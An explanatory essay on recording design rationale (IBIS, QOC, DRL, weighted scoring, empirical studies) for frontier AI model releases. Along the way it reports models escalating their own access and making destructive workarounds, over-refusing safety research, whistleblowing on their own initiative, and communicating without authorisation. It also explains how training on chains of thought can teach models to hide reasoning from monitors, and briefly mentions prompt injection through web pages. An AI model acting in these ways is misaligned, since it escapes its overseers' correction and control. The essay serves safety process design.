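# Design rationale records for frontier AI model releases

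## What is a design rationale record, and what would it record in a frontier model release?

Design rationale is the set of reasons behind a design choice, including which alternatives the designers rejected and why. Researchers have been developing ways to record it since the 1970s, so that a person who changes a system years later can find out what an earlier choice was for. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, also make a long series of choices, some of them for safety.

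Suppose an engineer at an AI company works on the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. The scores for one group of office tasks look wrong. The engineer suspects that the program would score more accurately if it could read the working notes the model writes before acting, and finds that a line in a configuration file withholds them. The version history shows when the line was added and the name of a colleague who has since left, but not the reason for it. The engineer also can't tell that a different group, which wrote the company's report on whether the model was safe to release, based part of its argument on the notes staying out of the scoring.

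The engineer is invented, but the setting is real. The working notes are what researchers call a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. The scoring program is a reward function, which is code or another model that scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to raise that score. If the reward function can read the chain of thought, training favours notes that score well, and the model may learn to leave out whatever would lower its score. According to OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, monitoring systems read these notes for signs of unsafe behaviour, and if models learn to obscure their reasoning under observation, the monitors become less reliable and safety tests may come out too favourable.

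Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error gave reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected the training of two earlier models. Webull carried a later estimate of at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Finding out which safety claims this bears on takes some work. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview does not appear to reliably hide the step-by-step reasoning it does in its notes, so a complicated covert plan would probably leave a trace there, but said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. A second argument, that the model is still poor at keeping secrets, depends on the same setting, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the error had some effect there too. Redwood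 Research, an AI safety group, faulted the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* for letting this happen more than once, but added that Anthropic's risk claims do not currently rely much on readable reasoning. So one line of configuration bears on at least two safety arguments, and even close readers have to estimate how much. The engineer could learn this only by reading some sixty pages that other people wrote for another purpose.

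### What a rationale record holds

Design rationale has no standard definition, as *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) points out. One definition it cites, from Rogers and colleagues, covers the decision problem, the alternative solutions and the arguments for and against them. Another, from Zhao and colleagues, covers only a solution and the arguments about it. The paper itself pairs an architecture problem P and a decision D with a rationale DR = {A₁, …, Aₙ}, n ≥ 1, where each A is one argument, such as an advantage or a trade-off. Under that formula, a single sentence in favour of the chosen design is a complete rationale, but it would do little for an engineer who wants to know about a rejected option. The broader definition on WPI's *What is Design Rationale?*, a university teaching page, would suit that engineer better because it includes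 the alternatives, the trade-offs and the argument that led to the decision.

Any document that states a decision, its alternatives and its reasons can serve as a design rationale record. *The 1992 Workshop on Design Rationale Capture and Use* (Lee, 1993) describes a range of forms, from electronic notebooks in ordinary language, through templates with fixed slots, to formal representations. The notations IBIS and QOC are in the middle of that range.

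Engineers already write specifications, which state what a system must do, for example, that the reward function must receive the model's actions and final output. They also keep commit logs, which record who changed which line of code and when, usually with a short message, and test results, which show how one version performed under one set of conditions. Even with all of these, MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* observes, people often have no idea what motivated a design or what its makers considered and rejected.

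*HCI in the software process*, a textbook chapter, has a good example of a test result that misleads when nobody knows the reason behind it. Some people in a trial try to set a microwave oven's four-digit, 12-hour clock to 14:45 and fail. The result is accurate, but designers who do not realise that these people think in 24-hour time may respond by redesigning the buttons.

Much of what a rationale adds is a record of the options designers rejected and the conditions under which they rejected them. According to the same chapter, later designers can adopt an old rationale as it stands if the context has not changed; if it has, they can check whether a rejected alternative now looks better. WPI's *An 'AI in Design' View of Design* also mentions that a rationale lets people redesigning a system avoid repeating old evaluations and choosing a known bad option again.

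For the engineer, a useful record might have five lines: the question (what may the reward function read?), the options (final output, output and actions, or everything including the chain of thought), the choice, the reason against the last option, and the safety arguments that depend on the choice staying the same. Most short definitions of design rationale do not include the fifth line.

### Where safety reasons arise in a model's life

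Companies divide the work of building a model in different ways and publish little about who decides what, so the teams named here for each stage are typical and don't describe any particular company.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. One safety decision is what to leave out. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic excluded publicly available alignment tests by filtering for canary strings, which are distinctive markers in a test's files. A model that has trained on a test can learn to pass it without behaving well anywhere else. A data team typically runs the filter, but the evaluators who depend on it may never look at its code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million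 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had a Claude model review its August 2026 risk report, and the review pointed to a data-exclusion mechanism that had failed repeatedly and to evaluations that had leaked into training data.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning it on examples of good conduct. Alignment researchers usually have a large say in choosing the examples. When Claude models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing safety datasets and corrected it. It did not train on safety research requests directly, because training on what a test measures can raise the score while doing little to fix the underlying behavior. Anthropic deliberately left other problems unfixed. One was whistleblowing, where a model reports suspected wrongdoing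 on its own initiative. Anthropic did not try to fix this because it had not done the root-cause analysis that a principled fix would need. Such a decision produces no commit or test result, so unless somebody writes down the reason, a newcomer will see a known bug with an easy fix.

In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the model practises in simulated settings called environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward there. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed destructive workarounds and attempts by the model to escalate its own access, Anthropic added environments that penalise such conduct. It gave no reward in them for finishing the task, since that could have taught the model to do the same things more covertly. Someone who later added a completion reward to match the other environments would undo this precaution, quite possibly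 without failing any test. Many people build environments, which may be why the chain-of-thought rule was broken. Redwood Research guessed, in what it called wild speculation, that many groups had worked in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for checking that every environment followed the rule.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluation teams have to choose which version to test, because training produces a series of saved copies, or snapshots, and variants such as a "helpful-only" model that has no safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several biological-weapons scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have hidden some of the model's ability. That reasoning holds as long as the earlier snapshot resembles the released model. Some tests also look odd to people who don't know why they were added. After its pre-release auditing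 failed to warn of severe misalignment, Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A colleague tidying up the test suite could easily mistake it for a broken test and delete it.

Safeguards are the protections around a model, including classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A safeguards team typically decides how strict the classifiers are. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, knowing that it would block some harmless requests, because the model's hacking abilities had grown while the classifiers still needed work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and it used significant computing power to extend monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. It also reported that Astra's monitorability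 had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone looking to cut the computing budget would want to know both facts.

Senior leadership usually makes the release decision, and at Anthropic the findings of outside testers feed into it. The decision is often about who gets which version. Anthropic released one set of model weights as Fable 5.1 for general use and as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small set of customers, so it left the risks of external use out of its risk assessment. If Anthropic widens access, it will need a new justification for leaving those risks out.

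Work on a model continues after release. Product staff edit the system prompt, which is the standing text a model receives before each conversation, and safeguards staff retune classifiers. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt on its chat site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so trimming the prompt for length could affect safety. Developers also revise their evidence. Three days after publishing its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that its attack tests had covered only one key component of the training monitor, not the full system.

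### Safety justifications

A safety justification gives a developer's reasons for judging a model's risks acceptable for a given use or release. Unlike a design rationale, which explains one choice, it draws on many choices, most of them made by other people, to support one conclusion. METR, an independent evaluation group, summarises an early example in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. Specifying the scope helps later readers see where they must stop relying on the argument. An invalidation condition is a stated circumstance in which the justification would no longer hold.

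Anthropic sets out its justifications in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each model release and reports the model's evaluations, safeguards and risk judgements. A risk report appears on its own schedule and covers all the company's models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, divides the case into numbered claims. One claim covers the incentives that training creates, and the next covers the contamination of tests. Such claims depend on each other. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted Anthropic's concession in the August edition that if the first claim is false, and the models do have strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims fail too. Part of the evidence for that first claim is that models struggle to keep things out of their chains of thought, and the engineer's line of configuration affects how far anyone can trust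 that evidence.

### Written down, linked, acted on

Anthropic wrote down its reasoning on whistleblowing. According to Redwood Research, the chain of thought in Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, was exposed to training because the company had unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. In that case, there may have been no settled reason to record.

A design rationale record should make it possible to link a later change to the reason behind the original design. The clearest case concerns the classifiers that stop Claude models from helping to build biological weapons. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use switched off those classifiers, along with logging, across the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's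 later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but its February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since corrected that report's risk assessment from very low to low. The classifiers' purpose was known throughout those eleven months, but nobody had connected the flag to the claim that depended on it.

The link helps only if someone acts on it. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar cited OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had noticed models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that the significance of this was not escalated. That warning sign came from a running system, but a conflict between a code change and a recorded reason can go unescalated in the same way. If a tool warned the engineer that two safety arguments depend on the line in the configuration file, the warning would matter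 only if somebody had to answer it before the change went in.

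## How do IBIS and QOC work, and how is a later change checked against them?

A tool could warn the engineer that two safety arguments depend on one line of configuration only if somebody had recorded that dependence in a form that a person or a program can trace. Design rationale notations split a decision into labelled parts joined by labelled links, so that a reader can start from the part that has changed and work out what depends on it. IBIS and QOC are among the best known of these notations, but both lack some of the links needed for this.

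### IBIS

Horst Rittel, a professor of design at the University of California, Berkeley, developed IBIS around 1970 for planning and public policy, where he thought the usual scientific approach was bound to fail. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, separated "tame" problems, which science had developed to handle, from "wicked" ones, which nobody can describe definitively. If a city wants less traffic, the problem may be its roads, its housing or its working hours, and each description points to a different remedy. Residents will also disagree about what a fair result would be. Rittel and Webber argued that such problems have no definitive and objective answers. Stumpf (1997), in *Argumentation-based Design Rationale*, applies the idea to design, saying that a design is better or worse rather than true or false, and that designers have no rule for deciding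 when they have specified enough.

Rittel proposed organising the argument, but people still have to make the decision. According to *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991), he rejected attempts to automate design reasoning and regarded settling a disagreement as a matter of judgement and politics. IBIS therefore has no procedure for computing the best answer. Despite its name, it is a method for setting out a debate, not a computer system.

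An issue is a question under discussion. A position is a proposed answer, and positions can exclude each other. An argument counts for or against a position. The participants resolve an issue when they accept some positions and reject the rest.

Stumpf applies this to a real design, a beach house that the computer scientist Fred Brooks began building in 1974, recording his reasons as he went. In the IBIS version, one issue is how to exploit the sea breeze, and a narrower issue under it is how to keep the house open to the breeze. One position is to use casement windows, which swing open on hinges. The arguments for them are that they give the largest opening and that they scoop in the breeze. Keeping the house open suggests a new issue, how to keep out moisture and salt spray, and another issue concerns corroding steel. gIBIS, a software version from the late 1980s, had nine types of link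 between such pieces, including "supports", "objects to" and "is suggested by".

Between 1970 and 1980 several public bodies tried IBIS, including the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German parliament. Fischer and colleagues report that none of these systems got past the pilot stage. Most of the attempts were well funded, and they doubted that this was a coincidence. One of them, Raymond McCall, had already attributed part of the problem to information missing from IBIS maps. A map could show that one issue resembled another or came after it, but not that the answer to one depended on the answer to the other. It also left out questions that nobody debates.

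McCall's variant, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), fixes both omissions. It counts every design question as an issue, whether or not anyone debates it, and replaces the earlier kinds of link with one: issue A "serves" issue B if and only if the answer to A affects the answer to B. If B also came up before A, A is a subissue of B. In a PHI map for a kitchen, the size of the family is an issue even though nobody debates it. If the family grows, a designer can follow the links from that issue to the decisions it influenced.

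AI companies also have questions of this kind that nobody debates. Anthropic's risk assessment, for example, depended on whether its contractor platforms ran the biological-weapons classifiers, which people at the company probably never argued about. A log of debates alone would not have included this question.

### QOC

QOC came out of research on user interfaces that began in 1988. A question identifies a key issue in the design, options are the possible answers, and criteria are the grounds for choosing among them. An assessment links an option to a criterion. In *Design Space Analysis*, a Naver Labs Europe project page on the notation, a solid line means the criterion supports the option, and a dotted line means it counts against the option. Both kinds of assessment compare the option with the other options for that question.

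*HCI in the software process* has a small example. A program offers a set of actions that the user can carry out with the mouse. The designer can show each action as a button that stays on the screen, or put them all in a menu that appears only when the user calls it up. One criterion is that the user can see every possible action at all times. The other is saving screen space. With plus signs for solid lines and minus signs for dotted ones, the QOC diagram comes to this:

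| How should the user reach the actions? | All actions visible at all times | Saves screen space |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons on the screen | + | − |
| A menu the user calls up | − | + |

The designer draws a box around the chosen option. Choosing the menu, for example, raises a consequent question, such as where on the screen it should appear, which has its own options and criteria. The finished diagram is a chain or tree of small decisions, each of which follows from an option above it.

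The table doesn't settle the choice, because each option has one plus and one minus and, according to the textbook, QOC has no way to show that one criterion matters more than another. Somebody who opens the diagram five years later, when screens are much larger, can see that the case for the menu has weakened, but not whether saving space was the deciding reason or a minor bonus.

IBIS and QOC differ most in when and why people write them. People use IBIS during meetings, and it keeps the order in which points came up. A QOC diagram is a tidied account that designers build alongside the product, and it can include questions that nobody asked aloud. Allan MacLean and colleagues set out the QOC notation in a 1991 paper. According to AcaWiki's summary of that paper, *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, they saw a QOC diagram as a condensed IBIS history that keeps what matters most to the logic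 of the choice. They expected arguments recorded on the fly to be less coherent than criteria that designers had time to reflect on.

The tidying makes it harder to check a later change. People who write with hindsight tend to give the reasons that best support the choice, which may not be the reasons they acted on at the time. Suppose a company withheld a feature mainly because its monitoring wasn't ready, but the diagram mentions only the risk of misuse. A later reader won't know to reconsider the decision once the monitoring is ready. An IBIS log might include the monitoring problem if anyone raised it in the meeting, but the reader may have to search for it. Stumpf cites a report from the developers of gIBIS that people often discussed uncontroversial points at greater length than the important disputes.

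### Richer and plainer alternatives

Lee (1989), in *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment*, set out a more elaborate notation, partly with later changes in mind. Lee objected that gIBIS does not represent goals explicitly. Someone who argues against the programming language Lisp because it is inefficient is assuming a goal, such as a short running time, but gIBIS leaves that goal implicit in the wording of the argument. If the goal later became less important, as portability might if the current version turned out to be only a prototype, it would be hard to tell which arguments to revisit. In DRL each goal is a separate object, and arguments attach to the link between an alternative and the goal it is supposed to serve. That link is itself a claim, which people can support, deny or qualify.

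DRL can also record the conditions on which an argument depends. In two of Lee's examples, C++ is a good choice provided it has a certain kind of debugger, and Interlisp, a dialect of Lisp, is viable as long as the only company marketing it survives. The second is effectively an invalidation condition, though Lee doesn't call it that. If the company fails, software could follow the links and mark every claim that relied on its survival. Much of this was still a plan in 1989, and according to the paper, the exact meaning of the language needed more work.

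Lee and Lai, in *What's in Design Rationale?*, judged DRL the most expressive of the existing notations, but using it takes effort. According to the HCI textbook, such a vocabulary may be too difficult to use in practice. Stumpf thought that DRL relies heavily on computer support, whereas people have mostly drawn QOC with pen and paper. Stumpf also found what looks like a serious flaw. DRL links alternatives to the goals they help to achieve but has no negative link, so a reader who finds no link can't tell whether the alternative fails to help or gets in the way.

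Many software teams use a simpler format, the architecture decision record. This is a short text file, usually stored with the code, that states one decision, its context and its consequences. It takes little training to write, but it has few explicit links to follow.

### The check, step by step

Suppose the designers have made their choice, and later a component changes, or a requirement, or some fact that they had relied on. Whatever the notation, the check comes to the same four steps:

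1. Find the decisions linked to the part that changed.
2. For each decision, find the assessments and assumptions that the change affects.
3. Reassess them, for the rejected options as well as the chosen one.
4. See whether the chosen option still stands. If it doesn't, reopen the decision, and repeat the check for any other decision that depended on it.

When the change is outside the product, as with the failing Lisp company, the reviewer starts from the assumption at step 2.

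Plain QOC is most useful at step 3, because it keeps the rejected options next to the chosen one. It helps much less with the other steps. It does not link an option to the part of the product that implements it, so an engineer who opens the configuration file cannot trace it back to the diagram. Designers can support an assessment with an argument that refers to data or a theory, but the basic notation has no separate mark for an assumption that might stop being true.

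QOC links decisions only by connecting an option to the questions that follow from it. If the team abandons the menu, the diagram shows that the question of where it should appear no longer needs an answer. But each criterion belongs to a single question, and Stumpf found it difficult to keep track of how questions in different parts of a large diagram affect each other. If two teams each choose an option because it is "easy to monitor", their reasons appear in plain QOC as two separate notes with the same wording.

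Brooks's beach house is a real case in which the reasons for a design choice weakened later. After the house was built, Brooks found that the steel mechanisms of the casement windows were prone to corrosion from salt spray and moisture, so low maintenance went from a minor concern to a major one. He also realised that the breeze varied so much that the size of the opening hardly mattered, which removed one of the original arguments for the windows. Steps 2 and 3 work quite well here, since Stumpf's QOC diagram shows which assessments to revise. Step 4 is difficult because casement windows are the diagram's only option for keeping the house open to the breeze. A reviewer would learn that the case for them had weakened but would have no alternative to compare them with.

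Burge and Brown's *Rationale-Based Support for Software Maintenance* presents SEURAT, a prototype they built that supplies several of the missing links. SEURAT works inside Eclipse, a program in which developers write code. For step 1, it adapts DRL and connects each recorded alternative to the files, classes or methods it explains, so a maintainer sees a marker on code that has recorded reasons. For step 2, it stores assumptions separately from other claims because they may stop being true. If a broken assumption causes a failure, the record may help the maintainer find other code that depends on it.

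SEURAT also checks the reasons themselves. It warns when a developer selects an alternative without arguing for it, or considers only one side of a known trade-off, such as flexibility against development time. Burge and Brown acknowledge that no tool can ensure that designers record all their reasoning. But a SEURAT-style link from the engineer's line of configuration to the option "withhold the chain of thought" would have shown the engineer the recorded reason when they were about to change the line.

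### Adding weights

In step 3 a reviewer has to reassess the options, and plus and minus signs provide little information for doing so. Falessi, Cantone and Becker, in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, recommend recording two separate numbers, one for how important each goal is to the decision and one for how well each option fulfils that goal. If the technology changes, a reviewer needs to revisit only the fulfilment scores, and if the requirements change, only the importance scores. Falessi and colleagues think this separation distinguishes their technique from others, and expect it to make records easier to maintain.

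To combine the numbers they take a rule from a cost-benefit method of the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre. For each goal, multiply its importance by the option's fulfilment score, then add up the results:

V(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a) + … + wₙfₙ(a)

Here V(a) is the total for option a, each w is the weight of a goal, and each f(a) is how well the option fulfils that goal. Basic QOC has signs but no weights, and its users don't add up assessments. As Stumpf describes it, the diagram supports a discussion of the trade-offs.

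This example and its numbers are invented. A company must decide how much web access its new model should have at launch. The options are no access, access through a filter that blocks risky sites and requests, and full access. The team scores each option from 1 to 5 on misuse resistance, usefulness and low cost, and weights these criteria 5, 3 and 2. Filtered access scores 4 on every criterion, so its total is 5 × 4 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 40. The last three columns give the totals at launch and after each of two later changes.

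| Option | Misuse resistance | Usefulness | Low cost | At launch | Filter proves weaker | Usefulness weight rises to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Filtered access | 4, later 3 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 35 | 47 |
| Full access | 1 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 45 |

At launch, filtered access wins by two points. Some months later, testers find that the filter lets through more than the team had believed, and the team lowers its misuse resistance from 4 to 3. This is a change in fulfilment, so the weights stay the same. Filtered access drops to 35 and no access now leads with 38, so the original reason for the choice no longer holds. With plain QOC, the team might well have missed this, because a filter that scores 3 still resists misuse much better than full access does, and a designer could reasonably have left the solid line as it was.

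The product team then asks for more weight on usefulness, perhaps because customers have started to expect web access, and the weight rises from 3 to 6. Filtered access again scores higher, 47 to 41, although the filter is as weak as it was when it failed the check and the product is less safe than the one the company approved.

This can happen without bad faith, since each edit is defensible on its own and different people may have made them months apart. The problem is that adding up the scores lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another. With the weaker filter, filtered access beats no access once the weight on usefulness exceeds 4, and full access beats both once it exceeds 8. At a weight of 9, full access wins by 60 points to 59, even though it has the lowest possible score for misuse resistance.

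### Required minimums

Some criteria in a QOC diagram can't be traded off against others. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, watched a group of software designers draw a QOC diagram for a device that controls a gas jet. One criterion was that the device must not lead to gas explosions. It appears in the diagram as the same kind of item as "must be simple to operate", and the designers also discussed low cost as a criterion. They presumably understood that a lower cost couldn't justify a greater risk of explosions. Someone who read the diagram later would probably infer this too, but a program that adds up scores would let low cost offset that risk.

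Lee noted in 1989 that some goals are more important than others and that some are "absolutely necessary". A simple way to include this in the scoring is to set a minimum score for each necessary criterion. The reviewer discards every option that falls below any minimum, then compares the totals of the rest.

Suppose the company in the example had set a minimum of 4 for misuse resistance. At launch, full access fails, while filtered access just passes and wins as before. When its score later falls to 3, filtered access fails too, leaving "no access" as the only option. No weight on usefulness can make filtered access eligible again. If the company still wants web access, it can repair the filter or add a new option, such as access to a short list of approved sites. It could also lower the minimum to 3, but someone would then have to openly propose a weaker safety requirement, which people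 would find harder to overlook than a new weight for usefulness.

Another advantage of the minimum is that the team only has to agree on whether an option reaches level 4. A weighted sum treats the step from 1 to 2 as worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which scores of this kind seldom justify.

That agreement may be hard to get. Once a launch depends on the difference between a 3 and a 4, people will be tempted to give a 4. If the team in the example had persuaded itself not to change the filter's score, filtered access would have passed the minimum and won with 52 points. The record should therefore define a 4, for instance as the filter stopping a stated share of a fixed set of harmful requests, and name the test that produced the score. The record should also list who may change the minimum.

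Rittel would probably have distrusted the arithmetic. If choosing between usefulness and safety is a political judgement, writing it as a 5 and a 3 doesn't make it less political. Stumpf had a related doubt about DRL, where new evaluations can spread through the whole system automatically, and thought it might be more useful to show designers the differing viewpoints and let them reflect. The numbers are easier to defend as a way to detect when a past choice no longer follows from its stated reasons, leaving people to decide what to do about it.

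The check won't catch a risk that nobody listed. Suppose attackers start planting instructions in ordinary web pages, and the model obeys them when it reads the pages. The team had defined misuse resistance as resistance to harmful requests from the model's own users, and in these cases the user has asked for nothing harmful. No recorded assessment changes, so filtered access keeps its total score. Somebody has to notice the gap, add a criterion and score every option on it before the check can produce a different result.

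## Do recorded reasons help people who change a design later?

Checking a change against recorded reasons is worthwhile only if people who have the reasons do better than people who don't. Researchers have seldom tested this. Burge (2008), in *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty*, reviewed more than thirty years of work on software rationale and found that many of the projects, if not most, had little or no empirical evaluation. The few experiments on the question mostly support keeping the reasons, but they are small, and none involved changing a machine-learning model.

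### Deciding again after the requirements change

The experiment by Falessi and colleagues comes closest to the situation of an engineer who inherits someone else's design choice. Fifty master's students in Rome took over the design of a fictional hospital management system. Its requirements had changed since the first version, and in the scenario the original designers had moved away and could not be consulted.

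Each student reconsidered two earlier decisions. The paperwork for one included the reasons, written as scores for how important each goal was and how well each option met it. The paperwork for the other gave only the designers' choice. Across the class, each of the ten decisions appeared equally often with and without its reasons. The students then went over the decisions again in teams of five.

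| | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both differences in correctness were statistically significant (p-values just above 0.02), but neither difference in time was. On one of the ten decisions, no student without the reasons chose correctly.

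The team figures are less dramatic than they look. Only nine teams remained in the analysis, and each team's result covered a set of five related decisions, so 67% and 11% represent six sets and one set. Among individuals, the difference was nine people out of 42. Falessi and colleagues had removed eight students and one team for rounding off their data, which is a good reason to discard their timings but a less clear reason to discard their answers.

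A bigger worry is that a decision counted as correct if it was the option participants chose most often. If the form led its readers towards the same option, more decisions would count as correct, whether or not that option was any good. This could easily have happened, because a student could get an answer almost directly from the form by adjusting the importance scores and adding up the totals. Falessi and colleagues did check the most popular options against their own view of which were most useful, and the two matched every time. But they had designed both the scoring method and the test, so an outside judge would have been more convincing.

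The students also worked under easier conditions than most engineers. They had eleven hours of training, including five in a full rehearsal. The researchers had prepared the records, so presumably none was out of date or missing the relevant reason.

### Finding what a change affects

The students in Falessi's study were told which decisions to reconsider, but an engineer who is about to edit a configuration file first has to work out what the edit will affect. Software engineers call this task change impact analysis.

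Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell tested whether written reasons help people who change a design later. Theirs was the only earlier laboratory experiment on performance that Falessi and colleagues knew of. Seventeen people from industry and universities analysed realistic changes to two complex embedded systems (computer systems built into other equipment). Access to a document explaining the architecture made people faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. The document may not have helped there, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit.

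The researchers had the document written after the fact. This is encouraging for AI companies, which presumably have many settings whose reasons nobody recorded at the time. Hindsight can distort reasons written down later, but that matters less for predicting the effects of a change, because people mainly need to know what depends on the part today.

In that case, a good list of dependencies might provide much of the benefit. Javed and Zdun (2015), in *The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Change Impact Analysis*, ran two controlled experiments on traceability links, which are recorded connections between parts of a system and related items. Participants looked for everything a change to the architecture would affect. Those with links missed significantly fewer items and included fewer wrong ones.

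These experiments tested links, not recorded reasons. A company could add such a link from the chain-of-thought setting to the two safety arguments that rely on it, without reconstructing the debate behind the setting. The engineer would then know whom to ask, but not yet whether the change was acceptable.

### What people want to know

Even a good rationale document leaves many questions open. Sutcliffe and Ryan describe a 1996 study in which Karsenty gave designers the rationale documents for an earlier design that they were going to reuse. The documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, such as why somebody had made a choice or what the other options had been. The remaining 59% included questions about the properties of interfaces and about how the product carried out its functions. (Sutcliffe and Ryan say the design was a mechanical one, while Falessi and colleagues call it a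 nine-month-old software project.)

For documents meant to explain reasons, 41% is a respectable share. But the engineer at the AI company would also have questions about how the system works, such as which training environments load this file and exactly what the reward function receives when the setting is off. A list of options and criteria doesn't answer these, so a rationale record has to be kept with an accurate description of the system.

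Researchers disagree about how often people look for the reasons behind a design. Herbsleb found that designers seldom asked about rationale. Stefik, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and colleagues interviewed designers of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems and followed them as they wrote and used documents on realistic projects. These designers frequently went to the documents to find out why somebody had made a decision, but the reason was often missing.

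Both findings could be true. People may give up on questions whose answers are never in the documents, and they can only ask about a reason if they suspect there is one. An engineer reading a line that withholds some text from a scoring program would have no reason to suspect that a safety argument depends on it. If Herbsleb's designers are typical, a company can't rely on engineers to look up the record, so the warning has to appear where they make the change, as SEURAT's markers do.

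*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* cites two controlled experiments in which the value of a piece of recorded rationale depended on its category, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on the activity it supported. A company that wants a record only for checking later changes can therefore probably keep it short. Assumptions would be among the last things to cut, because later changes are more likely to break them than anything else in the record.

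### When a coding agent makes the change

Engineers now hand many changes to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit software on their own. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how four of these agents choose between two working ways to write new code, using 5,625 trials. When the existing code consistently went against an agent's usual preference, the agent followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. Agents mostly followed the nearest files. They adopted an approach in 96% of trials when three examples of it were in the files closest to the task, but in only 4% when the three examples were in similar files elsewhere in the project.

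An agent with this habit would spread mistakes as readily as good practice. If the three nearest training environments exposed the chain of thought to the reward function, an agent building a new one would quite likely expose it there too.

A written instruction almost completely changed the agents' behavior. In one set of trials, all the existing code went against what the researchers wanted. Without guidance, the agents produced working code of the desired kind in none of 60 attempts. They did so in 38 when given an example of that code, and in 59 when given a written rule that explicitly took priority over existing code. In four open-source projects, such a rule raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120 trials.

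Zhu and colleagues tested rules, though, and an agent can follow a rule without knowing the reason for it. The rule "Never show the reward function the chain of thought" is enough for a new environment of the usual type, but it doesn't help much if somebody proposes to show the reward function a summary of the chain of thought. To judge that proposal, the agent or its supervisor needs to know that the rule exists to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring.

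Dillon and Varanasi (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, gave a coding agent access to recorded decisions, some with their reasons. Both work for Brief, the company that sells the retrieval system they tested. In one task, the agent had to add a button for exporting data. Company policy required every export to go through an audit-logging function. The code contained this function but didn't indicate that exports had to use it. Across all eight tasks, the agent with Brief's system earned 95% of the available points for following the team's decisions, compared with 46% for the agent that had only the code.

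The comparison was not a fair test of the records, because the agent with Brief also wrote a specification before it started and could consult the system during the work. It had thirty minutes per task. The other agent had five and took about five on average, so it may have hit the limit on some runs. Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that the different workflow probably contributed to the result, but they didn't measure how much.

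A wrong record could do harm because agents follow written rules closely. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an architecture document helped a language model write code that better matched the intended design, and adds that such guidance helps "only if it is right". An outdated rule that takes priority over the code would presumably mislead an agent as reliably as a correct one helps it.

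Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, studied the people who supervise the agent. Aporia is a coding assistant based on QOC. It asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions, gives arguments for each answer, and keeps a list of the decisions. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference website, once with Aporia and once with an ordinary coding agent, and then described the rules that their code enforced. They got 4.7% of these rules wrong after using Aporia and 12.1% after using the ordinary agent. For example, one programmer wrote that outsiders could see nothing, but the code let them open the papers.

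The programmers couldn't look at their code while they answered, so most of the benefit probably came from having had to think about each decision. That is a good argument for writing reasons down at the time, but weak evidence that a stranger would benefit from reading them a year later, because these programmers were describing choices they had made within about the past half hour.

### Machine-learning models

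No published experiment appears to have tested whether recorded reasons help people who change how a machine-learning model learns. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a suitable format, in which a team writes a card for each language model configuration it tries and gives the reasoning behind every choice. The team also writes cards for the configurations it abandons, so that it can look them up when somebody suggests something similar.

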